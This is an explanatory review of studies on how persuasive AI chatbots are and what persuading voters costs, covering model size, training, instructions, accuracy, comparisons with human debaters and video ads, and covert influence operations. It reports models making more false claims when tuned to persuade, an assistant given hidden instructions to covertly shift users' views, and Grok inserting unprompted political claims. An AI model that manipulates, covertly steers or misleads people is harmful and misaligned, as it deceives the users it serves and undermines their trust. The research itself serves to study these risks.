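*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of model size, from spring 2024. Each of 24 language models wrote three messages of about 200 words arguing for each of ten American policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then asked how much they agreed with the position.

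Twenty-two of the models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave all 22 the same extra training in following instructions, so that differences in this training wouldn't obscure the effect of size. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time.

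Persuasiveness rose with the *logarithm* of model size. In a logarithmic relation, multiplying the size by a fixed number always adds the same number of points:

**effect = a + b × log₁₀(size)**

Here a sets the starting level and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The researchers' estimate implies a b of about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds about 2.9 points, and going from 10 billion to 100 billion adds the same amount, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. Doubling the parameters adds about 0.9 points, whatever the model's starting size.

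The returns may diminish faster than this formula implies. The developers of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters as a cautious minimum. Neither model was reliably more persuasive than one with 7 billion. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, also fitted the data slightly better than the logarithmic one. Extended to 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the largest models, the S-curve predicts a gain of only 1.25 points. A power law, which fits a little worse, predicts as much as 5. That difference would matter in a close election, but the 2024 data can't reliably show which curve is right.

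The researchers also examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each message for coherence, meaning whether it was in readable English, kept to the topic and argued for the correct side. After adjusting for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The smallest models often failed these tests, while the two commercial models passed every time, so if coherence is the whole explanation, larger models should gain nothing more from it. Hackenburg and colleagues are careful about this result because they hadn't planned the analysis in advance and couldn't randomly assign coherence to models. Something else that improves along with coherence might explain the result. A 200-word message also gives a very capable model little room to do better than a merely competent one.

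### Conversations

A model has more to do in a conversation than in a single message, because it can answer the other person's objections. In the 2025 British experiments whose one-month follow-up appeared earlier, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues used these experiments to test the effect of model size again, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political positions. They measured size by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's first, general training, which varied by a factor of more than ten thousand.

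Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The cleanest comparison is among open models to which the researchers had given identical conversational training, and there the gain was 1.83 points. (The 2.9 points for single messages isn't directly comparable. Compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, and the 2024 test included tiny models that could barely write an argument, which probably steepened the slope.)

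Among models with their developers' own post-training, a tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, and the researchers couldn't distinguish this from zero. It would be wrong to conclude that size has stopped mattering for such models. The interval runs from a loss of 1.18 points to a gain of 1.85, so it includes the 1.59 found overall. Developers also post-train their models in different and undisclosed ways, which can easily hide an effect of size. Four results from the third experiment show how much this matters:

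| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differ only in their post-training, yet the newer one moved opinion 3.5 points more in a direct comparison. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from size alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than two models that outside estimates put at several times its size.

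### Training, instructions and personal data

OpenAI presumably didn't post-train GPT-4o to change minds about British politics, so the researchers also tried training models specifically for persuasion. Their more successful technique used a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade most. It added 2.3 points to the average effect of two open models, which had been 7.3 points. The smaller of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much compute to train. People who don't own the largest models can therefore also run a persuasive chatbot.

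For commercial models, the same technique added only about 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest these models' draft replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. Training the open models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people added 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

A smaller experiment found the reverse. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training an open model on persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and a further stage that taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added nothing. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers had already trained this model on conspiracy websites, which could have left it with unusual room for improvement.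 The results are also rather noisy. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with most other research, and with about 170 people per group, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations could easily have gone undetected.

Changing a model's instructions is cheaper than retraining it. In the British experiments, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on deep canvassing, or on reframing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than both of these.

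The advantage of facts hasn't held up for every model, though. Chen and colleagues found no overall gain from the same fact-heavy instructions in their 2026 comparison of seven newer models. In their second experiment, the instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people agreeing from 17 to 20 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. GPT-5 was thus the most persuasive of the four models with simple instructions and the least persuasive with fact-heavy ones. Its 9-point drop is larger than the 7-point gap between the best and worst models when both kinds of instruction are averaged. A ranking of models based on a single set of instructions may therefore change with different instructions.

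Whether a model is instructed to persuade matters more than how large or new it is. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), models instructed to argue one side of a policy issue moved opinion by over 10 points more than the same models conversing normally. The researchers detected no persuasive effect without such instructions.

Giving the models personal data made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also the participant's age, gender, party and other details. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than one point. Targeting may add little because people already tell the chatbot what they care about during the conversation.

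### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive settings also produced the most false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check more than 466,000 claims from the British conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use many facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older GPT-4o but about 13 percentage points less accurate.

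The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, about 70% more than the 9.4 points in the average condition. Each conversation would contain about 22 checkable claims instead of 6, and some 30% of them would be inaccurate, up from 16%. A participant would therefore hear six or seven false claims instead of roughly one.

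The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one large open model to use invented information lowered its accuracy a little further but didn't make it more persuasive. Imitation training made open models nearly 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

A campaign has little financial reason to avoid inaccurate claims, however. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. If listeners don't penalise errors, the campaign's cost per lasting shift won't reflect them. An evaluator can report the number of false claims per conversation next to the cost.

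### Newer models and campaign videos

Chen and colleagues' seven-model comparison has the advantage of testing AI models and a campaign video side by side. In August 2025, the researchers repeated their experiment on in-state tuition with four newer AI models and a video of a human advocate. Conversations with the models raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. In the original experiment, the chatbot and the video had been about equally persuasive.

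Better models are the obvious explanation, but the design also changed. The earlier video lasted three minutes and the later one a minute or less, so the human side of the comparison may have become less persuasive. The shorter video can't fully explain the change, because the chatbots' own effect on tuition support also rose, from 15.5 percentage points to 20.3. Longer conversations could account for some of that rise, since the median length went from four turns to seven.

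AI models arguing against a minimum wage increase moved 13.6% of people to that position on net. The researchers had no video to compare this with, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page. Instead, they used the effect of an advertisement from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which gave 5.9%.

A second experiment, in November 2025, brought the total number of participants to 19,145 and replaced three of the models with newer ones from the same developers. Grok 4 took part both times, so it can serve as a rough yardstick for progress. On the minimum wage, the other models' results compare with Grok's as follows:

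| Developer | Model in August | Lead over Grok 4 (percentage points) | Model in November | Lead over Grok 4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |

All three leads grew, by 3 percentage points on average. We would expect this if newer models persuade better, but the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so chance could have produced the whole pattern. The task had also changed. In August every model argued against a higher minimum wage, while in November each argued against whatever the participant already believed.

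### AI models and human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance in the 2026 study whose ten-month follow-up was discussed earlier. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and earned bonuses for persuading people. The AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their lead was 5.6 points over the winners of a persuasion tournament for ordinary people, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 8.2 over a random group of crowd workers. No individual debater or crowd worker had an estimated effect above the AI average.

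The researchers then tried two ways of closing the gap. First, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but this didn't reliably improve their results. Then the researchers limited the AI models to human speed and length. The models, which normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, now took about a minute and a half to write 55 words, much like the debaters. Their 4-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

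This suggests that the models are more persuasive because they say more. When their speed and length were restricted, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with the amount of persuasion. Because speed and length were restricted together, it isn't clear which mattered more. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, however, heavier use of named sources and numbers was not associated with how much people's opinions changed, which is some evidence against the emphasis on claims.

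The human experts were also far more expensive. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, presumably more than a campaign would. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation costs £33 in wages, or nearly £5 for each of the 6.9 points they moved opinion. The AI models moved it almost twice as far, probably for a few pence of computing.

In the first two of these experiments, the AI models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 10.6 for commercial models in the 2025 experiments. The difference doesn't necessarily reflect a year's progress, because the later conversations ran longer, all the models had fact-heavy instructions, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected people to be persuadable. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and developers have since released more capable ones.

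### What a tenfold larger model does to the cost

Suppose a conversation costs $3.68, a figure explained in the next section. Inference costs 5 cents, and finding the person and everything else costs $3.63. If the conversation moves opinion by 10 points, each point costs 36.8 cents. A model ten times larger moves opinion by 11.59 points. If running it costs ten times as much, or 50 cents, the conversation costs $4.13 and each point costs 35.6 cents, a saving of 3%.

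The table applies the same arithmetic to the other findings. It is only a rough guide, because the starting points for these gains ranged from about 7 to 11 points, and the gains won't simply add up if combined.

| Change | Effect (points) | Cost of conversation | Cost per point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $3.68 | 36.8¢ | – |
| Tenfold larger model | 11.59 | $4.13 | 35.6¢ | −3% |
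| Tenfold larger, using the gain among developers' own models | 10.32 | $4.13 | 40.0¢ | +9% |
| Hundredfold larger model | 13.19 | $8.63 | 65.4¢ | +78% |
| Fact-heavy instructions | 12.29 | $3.68 | 29.9¢ | −19% |
| Post-training gap between the two GPT-4o versions | 13.50 | $3.68 | 27.3¢ | −26% |
| Personal data, if free | 10.43 | $3.68 | 35.3¢ | −4% |

The 3% saving is uncertain. At the lower end of the statistical interval for the gain from size, the larger model costs 1% more per point, and at the upper end it costs 7% less. The second tenfold increase is clearly poor value on these assumptions. It adds $4.50 to the cost of the conversation for another 1.6 points, or $2.81 per extra point, while the first adds 45 cents for about the same gain, or 28 cents per extra point.

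Whether the larger model is worth its price depends on inference's share of the total cost. The larger model raises the effect by 15.9%, but its inference costs ten times as much, so it lowers the cost per point only if inference makes up less than about 1.8% of the cost of a conversation with the smaller model. In the example, the share is 1.4%, just under the threshold. If finding people were much more expensive, so that a conversation cost $20, the saving per point would grow to 12%. The saving could never exceed 14%, even if inference were free. Someone who already has an audience and pays only for inference would spend more than eight times as much per point with the larger model.

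For the same reason, economising on the model makes little sense for a campaign that has to pay for attention. A model a tenth the size would save four and a half cents but lose 1.59 points, making each point 17% more expensive. Shortening messages is an equally poor saving. It could cut at most the five cents spent on inference, just over 1% of the total cost, whereas holding the AI models to human speed and length removed about 30% of their effect in the comparison with debaters.

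Persuasion-specific training also adds a running cost, because a model that chooses among twelve draft replies has to write all twelve. This raises the cost of inference to at least 60 cents. The cost per point still falls by 7% with the 2.3-point gain seen in open models, but it rises by 8% with the 0.6-point gain seen in commercial models.

Running costs may grow less than the assumed tenfold. Estimated training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, while the cost of running a model depends mainly on its parameters. A developer who increases both parameters and training text about 3.2 times uses ten times the training compute, but the model costs only roughly 3.2 times as much to run. Inference would then cost 16 cents and the saving would be 11%. Prices for a given level of ability also change over time, which matters more for a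 forecast than for a choice between two models on the same day.

### Do the effects of larger models last longer?

None of these studies compares how much of the effect lasts for larger and smaller models. The one-month British follow-up covers only GPT-4o, and the ten-month follow-up reports a single figure for six AI models together. The calculations above therefore apply only to opinions measured on the day of the conversation. They carry over to lasting opinions only if the same share of the effect remains whichever model a person talks to.

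A small difference in retention could change which model produces the cheaper lasting shift. If 40% of the smaller model's effect remains at the horizon, the larger model's 3% advantage disappears once its retention drops below 38.7%. If the larger model's retention were 50%, each lasting point would cost 23% less than with the smaller model. The ten-month retention figure is so imprecise that researchers would need far larger follow-ups to tell which of two models is cheaper per lasting point.

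## What does it cost to persuade one voter with a chatbot?

The most detailed estimate is that gaining one more supporter of a policy, measured five weeks after a chatbot conversation, costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. Chen and colleagues calculated these figures from the results of their immigration experiment and what they paid to recruit people in early 2025. They assumed that a video loses 99% of its effect outside a survey while a chatbot conversation loses none. If video keeps 14% of its effect, as their median expert expected, its cost falls to about $7.

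The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the published version gives $48 to $75 for chatbots and still $100 for conventional methods. The first experiment now has 5,150 participants instead of 5,198, a drop roughly equal to the number of people who left the opinion questions blank. The preprint itemises the spending behind each figure, so readers can examine each part of the estimate separately.

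### From an advertisement to a changed opinion

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to their chatbot. One was advertising on Meta, where they spent $199.74 in February 2025. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, and 55 people typed at least one statement. Advertising therefore cost $3.63 per conversation. Running the model added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68.

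The researchers estimated how many people the conversations persuaded by using the 5-percentage-point effect that remained five weeks after their survey experiment. At that rate, 55 conversations yield 2.75 net persuaded people, so the total bill of about $202 works out to about $74 per person.

The researchers calculated the cost per persuaded voter using a price from Meta users and a persuasive effect measured in an experiment with paid Prolific participants. They assumed that the conversations on Meta were as persuasive as those in the experiment.

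In March, a second set of Meta advertisements offered a $1 gift card for a conversation. The advertising cost $96.35 and the gift cards $168, and 102 people typed something. That's $2.64 per conversation including inference, or $53 per net persuaded person. About 1.2% of the people who saw this advertisement typed a statement, three times the share for the unpaid one. However, 59% of those who opened the chat never typed anything, and at least 66 of the 168 gift cards must have gone to such people. Counting only the 73 people who typed at least two statements, the cost rises to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per net persuaded person, about the same as without the reward. Even two statements is a short conversation compared with the median of four turns in the experiment.

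The third method was to pay Prolific members directly. Participants' pay, Prolific's fees and inference came to about $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per net persuaded person. The borrowed effect estimate suits this method best, because the researchers also ran their experiment on Prolific. But it would be hard to build a large campaign on people who have signed up to answer surveys.

These figures have a wide margin of error even if all the assumptions hold. With only 55 conversations, chance alone could put the true cost of an unpaid conversation anywhere from about $2.80 to $4.90. The 5-point effect is also rounded. The appendix gives 6.9 points for in-state tuition, which would lower the unpaid estimate from $74 to $53, the Prolific estimate from $48 to $35 and the video estimate from $100 to $71. The 95% interval for that effect is about 3.8 to 10 points, so the unpaid estimate could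 be anywhere from $37 to $98. But the average effect across the experiment's three policy questions was 5.3 points after five weeks, so 5 is a fair summary of all three.

### The price depends on the date

The same conversations look much cheaper if the campaign only needs opinions to change for a day. The table shows the cost per net persuaded person at three time horizons. The last cost is based on an effect of 1.8 points, which is the original 13-point effect multiplied by the 14% retention that Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months.

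| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Same day (13 points) | Five weeks (5 points) | Five to ten months (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $28 | $74 | $202 |
| Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | $20 | $53 | $145 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $18 | $48 | $131 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the 14% comes from other participants and models and describes average scores rather than numbers of supporters. Given the 3% to 26% range above, the $202 could be anywhere from $109 to $940.

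A campaign that needs opinions to hold until an election would therefore pay less by starting late. At the prices in the table, a conversation on the eve of the vote costs $28 per net persuaded person, and the same conversation the previous winter costs about seven times as much. Because campaigns know this, advertising gets more expensive as an election approaches, which would offset some of the saving.

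### The price depends on the policy

Chen and colleagues' second experiment in the same paper covered three policies and used a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. They measured opinions only on the same day. The chatbot costs in the table are based on $3.68 per conversation. The video costs are based on the researchers' assumptions that each view costs 5 cents and that 99% of the effect is lost.

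| Position the persuaders argued for | Chatbot effect (percentage points) | Video effect (percentage points) | Chatbot cost | Video cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 | $18 | $26 |
| No increase in the minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 | $29 | $52 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 | $61 | $51 |

Persuading one voter with the chatbot cost more than three times as much on restrooms as on tuition, and on restrooms the video was cheaper even after losing 99% of its effect. The long-run figures of $48 to $74 come only from the immigration experiment, so they may understate the chatbot's cost if voters are harder to persuade on most other issues.

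The cost also seems to depend on the direction of the argument. In their 2026 comparison of newer models, Chen and colleagues had each model argue against what the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26 percentage points among people who had opposed a policy, but lowered it by only 12 among those who had supported it. At $3.68 per conversation, persuading one voter costs $14 in the first case and $31 in the second, counting only the immediate shift. Both policies were liberal ones, so this could mean that the models argue better for liberal positions, that the conservatives on Prolific are easier to persuade, or that these particular policies are easier to defend than to attack. The researchers didn't randomly assign people's initial views, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

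### Is a chatbot cheaper than a video?

For the comparison with video, Chen and colleagues priced YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. According to data from Google, these cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. Campaign practitioners told the researchers that the real average was around $50 in the 2024 election season, so they used that figure. They then cut the video's lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. At 5 cents a view, persuading one person therefore costs $100.

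Some reduction is clearly necessary, because the survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention. But the researchers chose 1%, the lowest of the twelve expert guesses described earlier, which had a median of 14%. They chose it because field experiments often find that campaigns persuade hardly anyone, and because experts tend to be overconfident when they predict what will persuade people. The researchers' own earlier findings support these reasons. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found minimal effects in a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments on American general elections, and in 2024 Broockman, Kalla and others found that political practitioners were poor at predicting which messages work.

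Those are good reasons for going below 14%, but they don't point to 1% in particular, and the choice has an enormous effect on the result:

| Share of the video's effect that survives | At $50 per 1,000 views | At $8.10 | At $2.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest guess) | $100 | $16 | $5.40 |
| 14% (median guess) | $7.14 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| 60% (highest guess) | $1.67 | $0.27 | $0.09 |

Of the nine combinations, the researchers chose the only one in which video costs more than a chatbot.

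Chen and colleagues also counted some of the fading twice, which makes video look a little more expensive than it should. They told the experts that the effect was 16 percentage points immediately after the video and asked what share would remain in a real campaign one day after viewing, so the answers already allow for a day's fading. They then applied the lowest answer to the effect after five weeks, which had also faded during that first day. Nobody measured opinions after one day, so the size of the error is unknown.

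By contrast, the researchers assumed that 100% of the chatbot's survey effect would survive. If only 14% did, the cost with unpaid Meta advertisements would rise from $74 to $526. At 60% it would be $123, and at 1%, $7,360.

A conversation costs $3.68 and a view costs 5 cents, so a conversation has to persuade 74 times as many people as a view to break even. In the survey experiment, they persuaded about equally many. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, it is therefore cheaper only if video keeps less than about 1.4% of its own. In the 2026 study, newer models persuaded 1.5 times as many people as the video on tuition and 2.3 times as many on the minimum wage. That raises the break-even point to 2% for tuition and 3% for the minimum wage, assuming the effects last equally well. Both are still far below the experts' median.

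There is a decent case for discounting a chatbot's effect less than a video's, because the calculation already excludes everybody who ignored the advertisement. But some discount is still necessary, because the Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people recruited through Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiments, where the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Conversations that long are hard to reproduce with people who aren't paid to stay. Hedrih adds that people who know they are talking to an AI in a scientific study may see it as more neutral than they would in ordinary life.

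Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the large effects in studies haven't translated into real-world persuasion at all, which would mean a field discount of 100%. Tadepalli reasons that if any campaign or intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, we should see the results by now. This is a reasonable challenge, but low take-up could also explain the lack of visible results. If only four people in a thousand talk to the chatbot, hardly any opinions will change even if every conversation changes someone's mind.

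A campaign could also pay Prolific members to watch the teacher's video, which takes three minutes, needs no inference and worked about as well as the chatbot. That would presumably cost no more than the $48 for a conversation on Prolific. The gap between $48 and $100 therefore comes mostly from comparing people who are paid to concentrate with people who aren't, rather than from any difference between chatbots and videos.

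Chen and colleagues called their calculation a bounding exercise, and their main assumptions favour the chatbot. They concluded that chatbots don't yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, because it's so hard to get enough people to talk to one. More realistic assumptions would strengthen that conclusion. But "$48 to $74 against $100" isn't good evidence that chatbots are the cheaper persuaders, because the
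chatbot figure is a best case rather than a central estimate.

### What the estimate leaves out

Chen and colleagues included advertising, rewards and inference. A real campaign would have other bills to pay:

| Cost | When it arises | Included by Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, such as advertising or survey panel fees | Every conversation | Yes |
| Rewards for taking part | Every conversation | Yes, where they offered one |
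| Inference | Every conversation | Yes |
| Staff | Mostly at the start, then for supervision | No |
| Testing prompts and messages | At the start, and again for each new issue or model | No |
| Persuasion-specific training | At the start, and sometimes more inference afterwards | Not used |
| Legal compliance | Mostly at the start | No |
| Loss of reputation | Only if something goes wrong | No |

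The first three are *per-conversation costs*, which grow with the number of people who talk to the chatbot. Most of the others are *fixed costs*, which stay the same however many conversations the campaign has.

Testing can be a substantial fixed cost. Chen and colleagues ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts before they settled on their instructions to the chatbot. Those instructions also drew on years of research into doorstep canvassing, which cost them nothing extra. A campaign starting from scratch that wanted to compare two sets of instructions would need about 8,700 conversations, or roughly $21,000 at Prolific prices, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in support. Adjusting for people's starting opinions might save 40% of that. The campaign would also have to repeat the test when it changed models, since the same fact-heavy instructions made Claude Sonnet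 4.5 more persuasive and GPT-5 much less persuasive.

Staff costs depend on how closely people supervise the chatbot. In the first immigration experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of 258 words per conversation. A person would need about a minute to read that before it was sent, so at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, checking would cost around 25 cents per conversation. That is five times the cost of inference but much less than the $3.63 for advertising.

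Compliance covers election law, data protection law and the rules of the companies that supply the models. These rules don't seem to have deterred many campaigns. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for an OpenAI subscription during the current election cycle, despite the limits that leading AI companies place on campaign use. We can't tell from this how many of them broke a rule, since a campaign might use its subscription only to draft emails.

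A chatbot also carries a reputational risk that a video doesn't. A campaign can check a video before anyone sees it, but a chatbot writes something new for every voter, and about a fifth of the claims in the British experiments were inaccurate. This risk doesn't appear in the campaign's bills, but an evaluator could estimate its cost by multiplying the chance of a scandal by what the scandal would cost.

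### Spreading the fixed costs

With fixed costs included, the calculation becomes:

**cost per lasting shift = (fixed costs ÷ number of conversations + cost per conversation) ÷ lasting effect per conversation**

Suppose a campaign spends an invented $50,000 on staff, testing and lawyers before the first conversation. With unpaid Meta advertisements and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the cost per net persuaded person is:

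| Conversations | Fixed cost per conversation | Total per conversation | Cost per net persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50.00 | $53.68 | $1,074 |
| 10,000 | $5.00 | $8.68 | $174 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $4.18 | $84 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.05 | $3.73 | $75 |

Chen and colleagues' $74 is therefore the price for a campaign so large that its fixed costs have practically vanished, if finding people hasn't become more expensive by then. For a local campaign that has a thousand conversations, the same chatbot would cost more than fourteen times as much. (Video has fixed costs as well, since somebody has to film it, and the researchers left those out too.)

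### Three different bills

The estimate describes a *campaign* that has to buy its audience. Free inference would save it only a dollar of the $74.

A *platform owner*, a company that already runs a popular chatbot, doesn't have to advertise. If it pays only 5 cents per conversation for inference and the lasting effect is again 5 percentage points, a net persuaded person costs $1. If the effect in the field is only 14% as large, the cost is about $7, the same as for video under the experts' median guess, because a conversation and a video view then both cost 5 cents. If the user would have had the conversation anyway, even the 5 cents isn't an extra cost. But the assumed effect is much less certain here, because people open a chatbot to get something done and may never bring up politics.

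The owner's main expense would be the business it could lose if people found out. If it steered a million conversations at an inference cost of $50,000 and persuaded 50,000 people on net, it would spend $1 per person. A one-in-ten chance that this came out and drove away $100 million of business would add an expected loss of $10 million, or $200 per person. These numbers are invented, but a company with many customers would be risking a lot for a modest change in opinion. It could also influence opinion less conspicuously. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. This would give them an advantage even if every campaign had equal access to the models, and it would cost them almost nothing per conversation.

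A *covert operator*, such as a state that runs fake social media accounts, has to pay to stay hidden as well as to reach people. The best-known estimate of these costs, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), predates most persuasive chatbots. It examines how much language models could save propagandists who publish short posts. Using press reports about wages and workloads in Russian operations, Musser estimated that a human-written post cost 44 cents on average, with a possible range from 6 cents to $1.91. Generating a post with a model cost about a cent.

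The saving is smaller than those two figures suggest, because Musser expected that most operations would still need a person to review each post. Wages then remain the main expense, so the model saves money only if finding a usable draft takes less time than writing a post. If a person can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the operation breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser's average break-even point was about 25% usable drafts, and a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

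But content is only part of the budget. Musser notes that keeping up a network of accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If content made up a fifth of an operation's spending (a hypothetical share), cutting content costs by 70% would reduce the total by 14%.

Fixed costs also limit what an operator can gain from building its own model. If a model saves about 43 cents per post, it has to produce about 2.3 million posts to repay each million dollars of development, even if nobody reviews the posts. Musser concluded that training a model specially for propaganda was unlikely to pay, even for states that run many large operations a year. AI companies could make their models more expensive to misuse by monitoring them, but only if operators had no good alternative. If a freely downloadable model performed 90% as well, the best possible monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the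 cost of ten million posts, or under 2.5 cents each.

Musser's prices and assumptions about reliability date from 2023, and the analysis covers only the cost of producing posts. Writing a post for 70% less doesn't make persuading someone cost 70% less, because most posts reach few people and change even fewer minds. The finding that the model is a small part of the total cost has held up better. The main cost was wages for Musser's propagandists and advertising for Chen and colleagues.

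### Paying people instead

Human persuaders charge for their time, so each extra conversation costs about as much as the last. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to compete with their AI models, at rates from £12 an hour for ordinary crowd workers to £140 for professional canvassers. They also paid the participants who listened about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a conversation of median length (14 minutes), whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

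The costs in the table are the sum of the listener's pay, the persuader's wages for 14 minutes and the average bonus per conversation. The costs for the AI models include 20 pence for inference, which is a high guess. Effects are immediate and measured in points on a 100-point scale, so the last column shows the cost of moving one person by one point, not of changing which side they are on.

| Persuader | Hourly pay | Wages for 14 minutes | Average bonus | Effect (points) | Cost per point |
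|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | £12 | £2.80 | – | 4.7 | £1.19 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | £5.60 | £8.00 | 7.2 | £2.28 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £7.00 | £8.50 | 8.3 | £2.20 |
| Coached debaters | £30 | £7.00 | £10.00 | 9.7 | £2.04 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | £32.67 | – | 6.9 | £5.14 |
| AI models | – | £0.20 | – | 12.9 | £0.23 |

The crowd workers were the least persuasive group but cost the least per point of opinion change. The experts moved opinion up to twice as far as the crowd workers did, but cost three to six times as much per conversation. A canvasser paid £15 an hour instead of £140 would cost about 91 pence per point, still four times as much as an AI model.

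Canvassing would cost more per point of opinion change than using a chatbot even if the canvassers were volunteers. The listener's time alone would cost £2.80 per conversation, or 41 pence per point, because a canvasser moves opinion only about half as far as a chatbot does. The more a campaign has to pay to find each listener, the more money it wastes by using a less persuasive speaker.

The human figures also leave out preparation, time spent waiting for a partner and prizes for the best performers. The debaters' paid research adds an average of £13 to each of their 1,030 conversations and raises their cost per point from £2.20 to £3.78. This is a fixed cost, like testing a chatbot, but a debater can spread it over only a limited number of conversations, while a campaign can reuse a tested prompt in every conversation.

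These prices are for typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they may be more persuasive and where nobody pays the voter to talk. The table therefore can't show how much a chatbot would save over a doorstep campaign.

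## How often does persuasion happen when people use chatbots as they please?

The best evidence so far suggests that persuasion rarely happens when people use chatbots as they please. Velez and colleagues gave 1,422 people a general-purpose assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of one economic policy. Over eight weeks, the assistant mentioned the policy in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. Support for the policy moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

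Most of the costs so far depend on conversations that researchers or advertisers had to arrange. This experiment tests the case of a company that tries to influence its existing users without their noticing. Something similar, though clumsier, happened in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

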